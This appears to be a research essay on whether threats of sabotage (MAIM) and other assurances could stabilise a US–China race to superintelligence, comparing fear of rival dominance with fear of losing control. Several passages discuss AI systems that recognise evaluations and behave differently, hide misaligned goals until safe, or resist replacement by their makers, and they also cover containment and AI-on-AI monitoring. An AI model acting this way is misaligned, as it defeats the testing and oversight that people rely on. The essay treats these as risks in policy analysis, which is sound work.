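7. The target weighs costs and benefits when it decides.

Abecassis applies these conditions to MAIM as a whole and thinks the proposal has trouble meeting most of them. But states want to prevent different things under each fear, so a threat may meet a condition under one fear but not the other.

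### A forbidden lead or a forbidden activity

A state that fears a rival's dominance objects to the gap between the rival's AI and its own. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a large gap will open, because China has stayed only about six months behind in recent years and could probably steal the leader's models. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that neither side would have much reason for sabotage if both were confident that the gap would stay small. A small lead could still become a large one if AI research sped up.

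A lead makes an awkward red line because its size depends on both states' progress. Suppose China announces that it will not tolerate an American lead of more than twelve months, and the lead is ten. If a Chinese training run fails and sets China back three months, the United States crosses the line without doing anything new. The state making the threat would also like a twelve-month lead for itself, so it is unlikely to propose that no state may have one.

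A state that fears losing control can forbid an activity, such as running an intelligence recursion, for every country including itself. A government can then obey the rule without knowing how far its rival has got.

The boundary of the activity may still be unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude research in which AI only assists people, but Abecassis objects that AI's contribution grows gradually, so a developer can approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. The developer may do so unintentionally, because a model that improves at programming in general will probably improve at AI research too, and developers can extend its abilities after training. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

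Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if waiting for a recursion proved too late, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines. This would suit a government afraid of losing control, which gains from limits on its own data centres as well as its rival's, whereas a government that fears only dominance wants the chips for itself.

They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down.

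In both examples, the target gives up little by staying well away from the line. An AI developer that did the same would give up valuable research, and a government that feared falling behind would want to get as close to the line as it could. Vagueness is less of a problem when the target fears losing control and wants a safety margin anyway.

A rival may misread even a clear signal. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation was not about an AI race, but a government could similarly misread a rival's safety pause as cover for secret work.

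### Telling whether a rival has crossed the line

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will often misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but counting them doesn't reveal a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with much less infrastructure than American models needed. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once, including at least a dozen developing advanced models in the United States alone.

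Spying could make matters worse. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. The rival could respond with more secrecy or with false information that understates its progress.

The observer can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that China is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might instead miss a new type of model and do nothing until it was too late. If Washington fears dominance, it has to judge how far ahead China is, which requires an accurate view of both countries' best systems. The fear of losing control only requires it to find out whether a forbidden activity is taking place, but it has to watch every country capable of that activity.

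Fear of losing control can also make a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a recursion. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90% of the time, but if there were none, they would still report one 10% of the time. After such a report, the chance that the recursion is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%

Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of success, brings the attacker a loss of 0.3, and gains nothing if the project is harmless. If W is 1, a government that fears only dominance expects a benefit of about 0.13, which is less than the loss, so it holds back. If it also thinks a real recursion has a 50% chance of escaping control, and C is 2, the expected benefit rises to 0.39, and it attacks even though about two in three such reports are wrong.

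In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. A state that expected a sudden breakthrough would have to keep its sabotage ready at short notice, which would leave little time to check an alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of striking when a state crosses a line makes it more important to know whether one has.

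Arnold describes how threats of sabotage could escalate. Each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each wants to attack first. This escalation depends on the fear of rival dominance, because a government that feared only an uncontrolled AI would have no reason to start a conflict to protect its own project.

MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular if the state making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out. That state could threaten the rival's other industries until it let inspectors in, but he thinks such a policy would be unprecedented, and the rival would have good reason to resist blackmail.

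### How much sabotage can achieve

Wildeford and Delaney consider sabotage a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation is almost certain to cause terrible damage, whereas developers can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison is misleading because a saboteur under MAIM disrupts a project before it is complete rather than retaliating afterwards. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody would know who was responsible. They also consider today's projects easy targets because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

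There is a good case that sabotage can delay AI progress, but *Against racing to AGI* doubts that it can stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on large computing clusters in specific places. Developers might eventually surpass today's best systems without large data centres. Mutual deterrence would therefore slow both sides only for a while.

A state that fears a rival's dominance may be satisfied with delay. If it is six months behind and sabotage sets its rival back nine months, it can take the lead. Stealing the rival's model might work nearly as well. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. A state that fears losing control gains little from delay alone, and theft should alarm it because two countries would then have the dangerous model instead of one.

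Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* expects a state-backed project to have much better security than today's companies, and the project could use its own AIs to find and fix weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could then risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre that it wrongly believed held its rival's most advanced system. The same danger arises if only some states lose the ability to hack their rivals, since those states would have few other ways to stop a project they feared.

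Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could recommend against the highest level of computer security. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and disrupt them without using missiles. Someone who fears only dominance can accept this more easily. Weak security would also help criminals or a reckless government steal the model, which someone worried about losing control wants to prevent.

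A long stand-off might make AI harder to control. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the concern that each side would want AI systems that strongly favoured it, policed its rival and pushed back against threats. Training AI this way could encourage it to seek power. But states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and slower progress would give researchers more time to solve the problem. The paper therefore leaves open whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk overall.

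### Whether the target believes the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target might deter the saboteur. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before hacking an American project, and might decide that American superintelligence was the smaller risk. The United States could encourage this view by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines.

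Washington might also think Beijing was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

A government that threatens sabotage is easier to suspect of bluffing if it fears only a rival's dominance. It could tolerate the rival's project and hope to copy it, or rely on nuclear weapons to preserve its independence. Neither would help against an uncontrolled AI, so a government that really expected one would be more likely to carry out its threat.

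The target must first believe that the threatener really fears losing control of AI, which is unlikely while the threatener's own laboratories do the same research. Abecassis suggests that a threatener might prove its determination by escalating gradually. Closing its own project would be a less dangerous way to show that it feared losing control.

### What the target gains by stopping

A target may believe the threat and still have no reason to stop. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, write that stopping would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The target loses its programme either way, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

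To see when this objection holds, suppose the target will finish first unless sabotage stops it. With W at 1 and C at 2, its finished project is worth 1 − 3q. Let S be the value of stopping, and s the chance that sabotage works. If successful sabotage leaves the target in the same position as stopping, apart from some extra harm D, continuing is worth

s × S + (1 − s) × (1 − 3q) − D

D covers wasted investment and any further punishment, and the target suffers it whether or not the sabotage works. It does better to stop if

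D > (1 − s) × (1 − 3q − S)

If D is zero and the target would rather finish its project than stop, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to work, as Rehman and colleagues object.

The value to the target of stopping, S, depends on what the threatener does next. If the threatener also holds back, S is 0.5. If it builds superintelligence itself, S is −2q, because the target gets 0 if the threatener keeps control of the AI and −2 if it doesn't. The table gives the smallest D that would persuade the target to stop when sabotage has an 80% chance of working.

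| Target's estimate of q | Threatener also holds back | Threatener builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 20% | No threat needed | 0.16 |

Stopping a target that sees no risk of losing control takes twice as much extra punishment if the threatener plans to build its own superintelligence. At a 10% risk, it takes more than four times as much. At 20%, the target would willingly join a mutual halt, but would stop alone only under a substantial threat.

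A threat therefore works much better with a believable promise that the target will be safe if it stops. A government that fears only dominance would struggle to make this promise believable, because once its rival had stopped, it could build superintelligence alone and get 1 instead of 0.5. If it put q above about 17%, it would do better under mutual restraint and so would have its own reason to keep the promise.

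Delaney makes a similar prediction about China. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if it were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, China would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the two countries' choices as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The incentives to compete get stronger when the model adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes shared risks, such as misaligned AI, that accumulate over time.

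The threatener's own restraint also affects whether its demands seem legitimate. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for dominance better, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. Their argument is more convincing when the threatener follows the rule it wants to enforce. Otherwise, the target may reasonably see the threat as part of a rival bid for dominance.

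Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats can be useful against a state that refuses to stop. Protecting its project from sabotage would use resources that could have gone into research. If the state hardened its data centres and rejected negotiations, it would also reveal its intentions. If the threatening state reserved its harshest response for the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the target might choose safer ones.

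Safer methods would reassure a government that fears losing control more than one that fears dominance, whose rival could still be in the lead.

### Leaders who may not respond

All these calculations assume that the target's leaders weigh possible gains against possible losses. Abecassis thinks caution might make deterrence easier. Leaders who dread losing a huge investment or starting a war may refuse a gamble that looks favourable by these calculations. But if they expect a rival to dominate them once they stop, they may think stopping is riskier than continuing.

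Abecassis suggests that a government might let private companies pursue superintelligence because it fears that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. Foreign threats would then have to overcome the government's fear of a rival's dominance before they could affect the companies. A government that feared losing control would have its own reason to restrain the companies.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who thinks of superintelligence as an ordinary product will not expect anyone to attack a data centre over it. Nuclear crises carry a similar risk that somebody "doesn't get the word". Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once security officials understand the stakes,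 and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

How a threatener explains the danger to officials could matter. Warning that superintelligence would let one country dominate the world also gives the target a reason to want it, while warning that nobody could control superintelligence makes it less attractive.

### What players did in simulated races

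Simulated races give some indication of how people might react to sabotage, although the players have far less to lose than real leaders. In Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play governments and AI companies. The facilitators had run 43 games over four years when they published their findings in 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally ended up racing and often gave safety a low priority while telling governments that they cared about it. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The fear of dominance would lead us to expect this, since the governments were reacting to their position in the race.

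TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back China's AI development. The moderator told the players this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Across the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

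In Abecassis's exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams treated mutual sabotage as one of the drawbacks of racing. He does not report how many games he saw or what the players feared. But if the teams had mainly feared losing control, they should have been more willing to stop their own work.

In the exercise by Predd and colleagues, belief in a first-mover advantage went with a more aggressive response, which also points towards the fear of rival dominance.

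Another exercise in the same RAND series, Robot Insurgency, deals directly with loss of control. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the scenario, in which players acting as a committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to an attack by rogue AI. In the first turn, the players did not know who was attacking. The exercise shows what a government might face after losing control, but a threat of sabotage has to work earlier, while a rival still thinks its project is safe.

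The players' uncertainty about who the attacker was would matter in a real stand-off too. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods or attack without a clear operator. A government expecting sabotage from its rival might then retaliate for an attack that no government had ordered.

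## What assurances would satisfy each fear

A government that fears its rival's dominance needs to know what the rival will do once nobody can stop it. Sincere promises help only a little, because the rival's current leaders may not know what they or their successors would do with that much power. If a government instead fears losing control of AI, it needs to know how an AI system will behave. The sincerity of the engineers who built the system doesn't help at all with this, because they may honestly believe it is safe and be wrong.

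An *assurance* is any promise, fact or arrangement that gives a rival reason to think that what it fears will not happen. Few assurances calm both fears, and some calm one by making the other worse.

### Promises about how a winner will behave

The strike condition shows how believable a promise has to be to prevent a war. Take the earlier laggard, which gets nothing if its rival wins, values mutual restraint at 0.5, and could launch a strike that costs it 0.3 and has an 80% chance of success. The leader promises to treat it as an equal after the race, which would be worth 0.5, and the laggard thinks there is a probability b that the promise will hold. Its expected loss from the leader's project falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5b, so it gains by attacking only if

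0.8 × (0.5 − 0.5b) > 0.3

The laggard will not attack if it sees more than a 25% chance that the leader will keep its promise. But unless it is certain the leader will, it would still prefer that nobody built superintelligence. A promise the laggard doubts may therefore prevent an attack without giving it any reason to stop racing.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests that the United States and China start by formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that nobody thinks it plans to subjugate them. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

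The pledge not to attack reassures the leader, whose data centres are the more likely target. It does little for the side that is behind, which would have to give up its means of stopping a project it fears. The pledge of restraint does address that side's fear, but after power has shifted, only the winner's own scruples and habits would enforce it.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and they trust actions more than words. A government that races hard will have more trouble reassuring its rival, but one that holds back shouldn't expect much credit at first.

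A rule built into the AI might outlast the government that made the promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could write such a rule into its *model specification*, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The rule would require the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same rule. The second requirement is essential because otherwise a later president could order a replacement.

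A rule built into the AI against overthrowing governments could still bind after power had shifted, because the AI that gave the winner its power would also enforce the promise. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need to know that the finished AI followed the rule, that it would do so even against its operators' orders, and that no second version existed. Even then, the rule would not stop the winner from demanding trade concessions or territory.

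The rule also requires an AI that resists its own makers. To someone who fears losing control, a superintelligence that prevents people from replacing it sounds like the very outcome to avoid. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that, to protect democracy at home, a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Both ideas could protect people from a government that abuses its AI, but only once researchers learn how to give an AI principles that it reliably keeps.

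### Arrangements that limit the shift in power

A leader can also try to make its success less threatening by sharing the benefits. Mueller lists technology exchanges and joint projects between American and Chinese companies among the possible incentives. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time, depend on good behaviour, and come with terms that leave little to gain from breaking the deal.

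If the laggard is promised a yearly share of the profits, the winner could later stop paying. Shared benefits are most reliable when they give the laggard power of its own to fall back on, such as chips, factories or a copy of the AI, although a winner with a decisive advantage might be able to take these too.

Joint development goes further, because no partner would finish ahead of the others. Mueller suggests that even from outside the project, China might find a multinational effort less alarming than an American one if it expected America's allies to moderate American intentions. After the shift, this assurance would last as long as no member could take the finished system and expel the others. The allies would therefore need some physical control over the computers, since a seat on a committee would not stop the host country from shutting them out.

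If the two sides stay level, they don't have to rely on promises about what a winner would do. Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes this approach. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains on Astral Codex Ten that both countries would train AI under a shared ceiling on its abilities, which they would raise together. The resulting systems would be available to everyone in the world. But equal AI would not guarantee equal power. If two economies of the same size grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. Plan A therefore also confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties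 monitor.

The parties would also need protection in case the agreement collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. A project that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the computers the other has added since the deal.

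A kill switch could make the new chips stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. If either country worried that hackers could defeat the switch, both could build their new data centres abroad instead. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so that each can seize the other's sites if the agreement fails. The operators would probably destroy their own chips first, which would also put the sites out of use without missiles landing on either country's home territory.

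This gives the laggard a continuing hold over the leader, so it is a much stronger assurance than a promise. It could still fail if a secret advance in AI let one side disable the switches or defend its foreign sites. Shutting down a rival must also continue to harm the country that does it, or that country might shut down a rival that had kept the agreement.

Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike are the assurance most likely to last after power has shifted, because they do not depend on the winner's goodwill. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon concludes that governments therefore have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. He acknowledges that AI could still lead to nuclear arms races and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. Mueller attributes mutual nuclear vulnerability far more to the difficulty of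 missile defence than to American willingness to be vulnerable.

A state leading in AI could reassure a rival by accepting limits on missile defences and on systems that track submarines, which would help preserve the rival's nuclear deterrent. That would protect the rival against invasion, but not against falling behind for decades. It would not address the fear of losing control, because the threat of nuclear retaliation does not deter an AI that has no cities to lose.

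### How far tests and inspections can show that an AI is safe

Tests in late 2026 could reveal dangerous behaviour but could not show that a model was free of it, as the AI Security Institute's December warning implies. Leading models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Kokotajlo thinks this is one of the main reasons for caution, because an AI that knew its goals were unacceptable might hide them until it no longer had to.

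To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous hidden goals. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, while a dangerous one that cannot recognise the test passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

If a dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 91% of the time. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is then still about 19%. A pass provides almost no assurance in this case, even though the result looks the same in both cases.

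A good result would also apply only to the model that produced it. Kokotajlo expects several changes in design and many more training runs before superintelligence, and any of these could introduce a new problem. He thinks a decade would probably not be enough for people alone to solve alignment, but that it might take a few years with the help of vast numbers of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers.

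Outside inspection can show whether developers are following the rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a scientific advisory board, lists several claims that inspectors might check, including how a developer trained a model, which safety tests and precautions it applied, and how much computing power it used. An inspector could confirm that a company had done everything it promised and still not know whether its AI was safe.

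How often inspectors visit also matters. Kokotajlo points out that a company could take risks for a month between inspections. Even permanent on-site auditors might mistake an attempt to train a superintelligence for harmless alignment research. He would rather have developers publish continuous records from their research data centres, while keeping customers' conversations private. Rival companies and independent scientists, as well as government inspectors, could then spot dangerous work. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that people could learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it.

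A government may not need to trust an AI's goals if it can contain the AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A relies mainly on containment in the mid-2030s, when the parties pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Their data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the contained AI, while people and specially trained AIs looked for weaknesses in the defences. Even supporters of the plan do not expect these measures to hold a superintelligence, so containment can reassure people only about weaker systems.

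Limits on computing power provide assurance without requiring anyone to understand an AI's goals. Developers who lack the computers to train a superintelligence cannot yet build one with dangerous hidden goals. A milder limit could slow progress without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that American companies could be required to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and thinks it would be easy to enforce.

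Such a rule might reduce the United States' lead less than it seems. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese companies depend so heavily on American ideas that slowing American research would be the most effective way to slow China's. If he is right, the leader can take a substantial step against loss of control without increasing its own fear of rival dominance. But the limit would only delay the danger, and a laggard would have no guarantee that the leader wouldn't use the rest of its computers in an emergency.

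### Why a verified halt serves both fears

A verified halt addresses both fears because it prevents superintelligence from existing. No government then has a decisive advantage to abuse, and no superintelligence can escape. Inspectors' work is also easier because they can look for large computers and forbidden research instead of judging a government's intentions or a machine's goals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes such a halt, for decades if necessary.

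The supply of advanced chips is a practical place for inspectors to start. According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments could order these companies to supply only licensed customers and let each other's inspectors verify compliance. The governments would also trace the chips already in use and move them to data centres that both sides monitor.

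Some of this could begin straight away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location could later reduce the need for visits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

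The AI Futures Project expects its monitoring equipment to take one to two years to develop. In an interview, Kokotajlo estimated that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. This is little compared with the cost of the data centres, so the difficult part is getting governments to want the equipment early enough.

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI. They usually agreed too late, often after a superintelligence had escaped. A government that waits for an emergency may therefore reach an agreement without the equipment to verify it.

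Smuggling could also prevent a halt that both sides want. If China cannot locate all the chips in its territory, it cannot prove that no secret project has the missing ones. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that badly enforced American export controls are worse than either strict controls or none. Beijing's ability to find every Chinese chip and show it to inspectors matters more than Washington's ability to find them.

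A halt would probably still work if a small number of chips were unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's AI chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Some researchers think a small project could move much faster, but Kokotajlo replies that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's large projects could do so in a few months. People who expect small, hidden projects to succeed should therefore be even more worried about leaving the large ones unrestricted.

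This reply shows why a halt would be valuable, but it does not make one easier to verify. If a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years, inspectors would have to find almost every chip. The prospect of faster AI progress therefore increases both sides' need for a halt while making it harder for them to rely on one.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states can verify agreements on AI at all. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, so inspectors would have to look closely. But AI is also part of so many other systems that a close look could reveal military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections pose less of this problem, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

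Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. A project to build it would need unusually large data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI, and the economy does not depend on superintelligence because it does not exist yet. They suggest keeping the computers that train advanced AI separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without learning about the military systems.

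Both arguments can be right, because it is much easier to check whether a giant training run is happening than to check what every army does with AI. But the hopeful case depends on superintelligence continuing to need giant data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder. This is why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips.

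### Where the assurances clash

Convincing proof that an AI is under control would reassure someone who fears an accident, but it would alarm a rival who fears dominance, and it could remove the owner's only reason for restraint. Researchers would do better to announce such a result after the owner and the rival have agreed on how to keep either from pulling ahead.

Plan A would have developers publish their methods, partly so that companies in other countries could catch up. This helps to calm the fear of dominance, but it also teaches more people how to build dangerous AI, which would matter a great deal if the agreement collapsed. The plan would keep model weights secret so that criminals could not remove the models' safeguards, but a government with its own data centres could still use the published methods to train a new model.

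Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the growing stock of computers could make a collapse of Plan A worse. The extra computers add little danger in the eyes of someone who already thinks a race is 99% likely to kill everyone. But they could make the situation far more dangerous if the chance of extinction was only 10% and a lack of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion. The option of destroying the computers is therefore central to Plan A. A complete halt that also froze the number of chips would avoid most of this problem, but it would give up much of the benefit from better AI.

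States also have to choose between openness and defence. Katzke and Futerman discuss an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman for why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to know that a country is keeping the agreement, but anything else they see might help their own country defeat it in a war. Both sides may then prefer an expensive arms race to an agreement that would benefit them. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence would benefit states enough for them to accept losing some secrets.

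Hardening data centres creates a similar trade-off. It could deter a rival that would otherwise start a war in the belief that an attack would be easy. But the rival might see it as preparation to break an agreement and build superintelligence under that protection. Mueller writes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". Leaving data centres exposed would also be difficult, because the American AI industry is very large and belongs to private companies that may not want their facilities left open to attack.

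How a government protects its data centres can also make verification harder. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and conceal parts of its AI industry so that no single attack can destroy it. But inspectors need the chips to be at known sites, preferably large ones. A government could reduce this conflict by declaring every site, allowing the rival's monitoring equipment inside, and protecting the sites against outsiders.

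Some measures help without creating this problem. Mueller recommends better ways to identify who is behind a covert attack, which would discourage sabotage without threatening anyone. Stronger defences against hacking and disease would also protect a country from a hostile government or an escaped AI, though probably not from a superintelligence determined to defeat them.

### Which fear each proposal would calm

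Researchers have proposed several ways to make the approach to superintelligence less dangerous. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each would satisfy the two fears.

| Proposal | Fear of rival dominance | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Calms it if the advantage comes gradually | Helps with accidents people can recover from |
| Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout | Calms it in the country that prepares | Does little |
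| Mueller's reassurance options | Calm it while the rival can still respond | Help mainly through talks on shared risks |
| Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel | Calms it if no decisive advantage is possible | Does little |
| MacAskill's convention | Gives rivals a say before power shifts | Provides a short pause |
| Plan A | Calms it while both sides stay level | Reduces the danger but does not remove it |

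Mazarr's strategy, *Resilient Equilibrium*, combines pledges, intelligence-gathering, continued AI investment and national resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains supremacy. If so, a state that keeps up and protects itself has little reason to attack. He also wants better ways to detect and recover from accidents with AI. He accepts that the situation would be different if one breakthrough could change the balance of power. His strategy would be much less reassuring in that case, or if the first serious accident could kill everyone.

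Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and improve the country's defences, so that the United States had less to fear from coming second. It does not try to win the race or slow it down. China might feel no safer unless it made similar preparations, and could even feel threatened by the new American defences. Since both countries would continue to develop AI at full speed, neither would have any more assurance that AI would stay under control.

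Mueller's incentives and reassurances address the rival's fear more directly. He thinks they may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now. He still recommends that the two governments discuss how to reduce shared AI risks and find uses of AI that benefit both. This could make the present situation a little more attractive than war, but he points out that one side's vulnerability to punishment reassures its rival only if the rival believes the punishment would be severe enough. The rival would stop believing this if the other side gained a decisive advantage.

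Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might digitally watermark military systems, run them on separate hardware and require them to explain their decisions. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. When governments regulated chemical weapons, for example, American chemical companies stood to lose $600 million a year if shut out of the regulated market.

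The cartel could make ordinary military competition less secretive, but Vaynman and Volpe say it would work only if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage. It therefore cannot calm the fear of dominance when that fear is greatest. A label would also not show whether an AI was under control, and a company could build a superintelligence as a civilian product.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed holding an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would commit in advance to pausing AI development for a month once experts decided that AI had crossed a threshold. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help write treaties on AI, new weapons and other urgent problems. These countries would still have some influence at that point because they could threaten to withhold equipment or steal the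 technology.

MacAskill acknowledges that the United States would probably make the final decisions and might afterwards be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. The convention would therefore calm the fear of dominance only if it produced something that could still restrain the winner, such as joint control of future AI development. A month is also far too short to solve alignment, though the delegates could agree to extend the pause.

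Plan A comes closest to satisfying both fears because it combines a ban on rapid intelligence explosions with parity and a way to undo each side's gains. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year. If researchers had still not solved alignment, the pause could continue. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. That risk would be too high for a government that considered an uncontrolled AI nine times as bad as a safe win was good, unless the alternatives were worse, as Kokotajlo believes they are.

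*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments could watch and destroy each other's computers but contains almost no procedure for reaching agreement. That could be a serious weakness when they had to decide whether to raise the ceiling on AI's abilities. If Washington thought the next generation of AI was safe and Beijing did not, one of them would have to give way, or both could lose their new computers.

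## What nuclear history shows about the two fears

Since 1941, governments have bombed some foreign nuclear sites, planned to bomb others, and left many alone. They have also signed treaties about nuclear dangers that cross borders. These decisions offer some evidence about how each fear affects what governments do. No bomb has escaped human control in the way a superintelligence might, so the nearest nuclear counterpart to the fear of losing control is the fear of *shared harm*, meaning damage that reaches everyone no matter who caused it.

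| Case | Main fear | Restraint at home | Attack | Assurance on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and the Soviet bomb, from 1945 | Rival's power | None | No | International control, which Moscow rejected |
| United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | Rival's power | None for this reason | No | A promise not to use the bomb first, made after the test |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Rival's power | None | Yes | International inspections |
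| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Rival's power | None | Yes | None, because Syria kept its reactor secret |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, from 2025 | Rival's power | None | Yes | Inspections, and later a promise to dilute uranium |
| Radioactive fallout, 1954–63 | Shared harm | Tests moved underground | No | A treaty that each side could check from afar |
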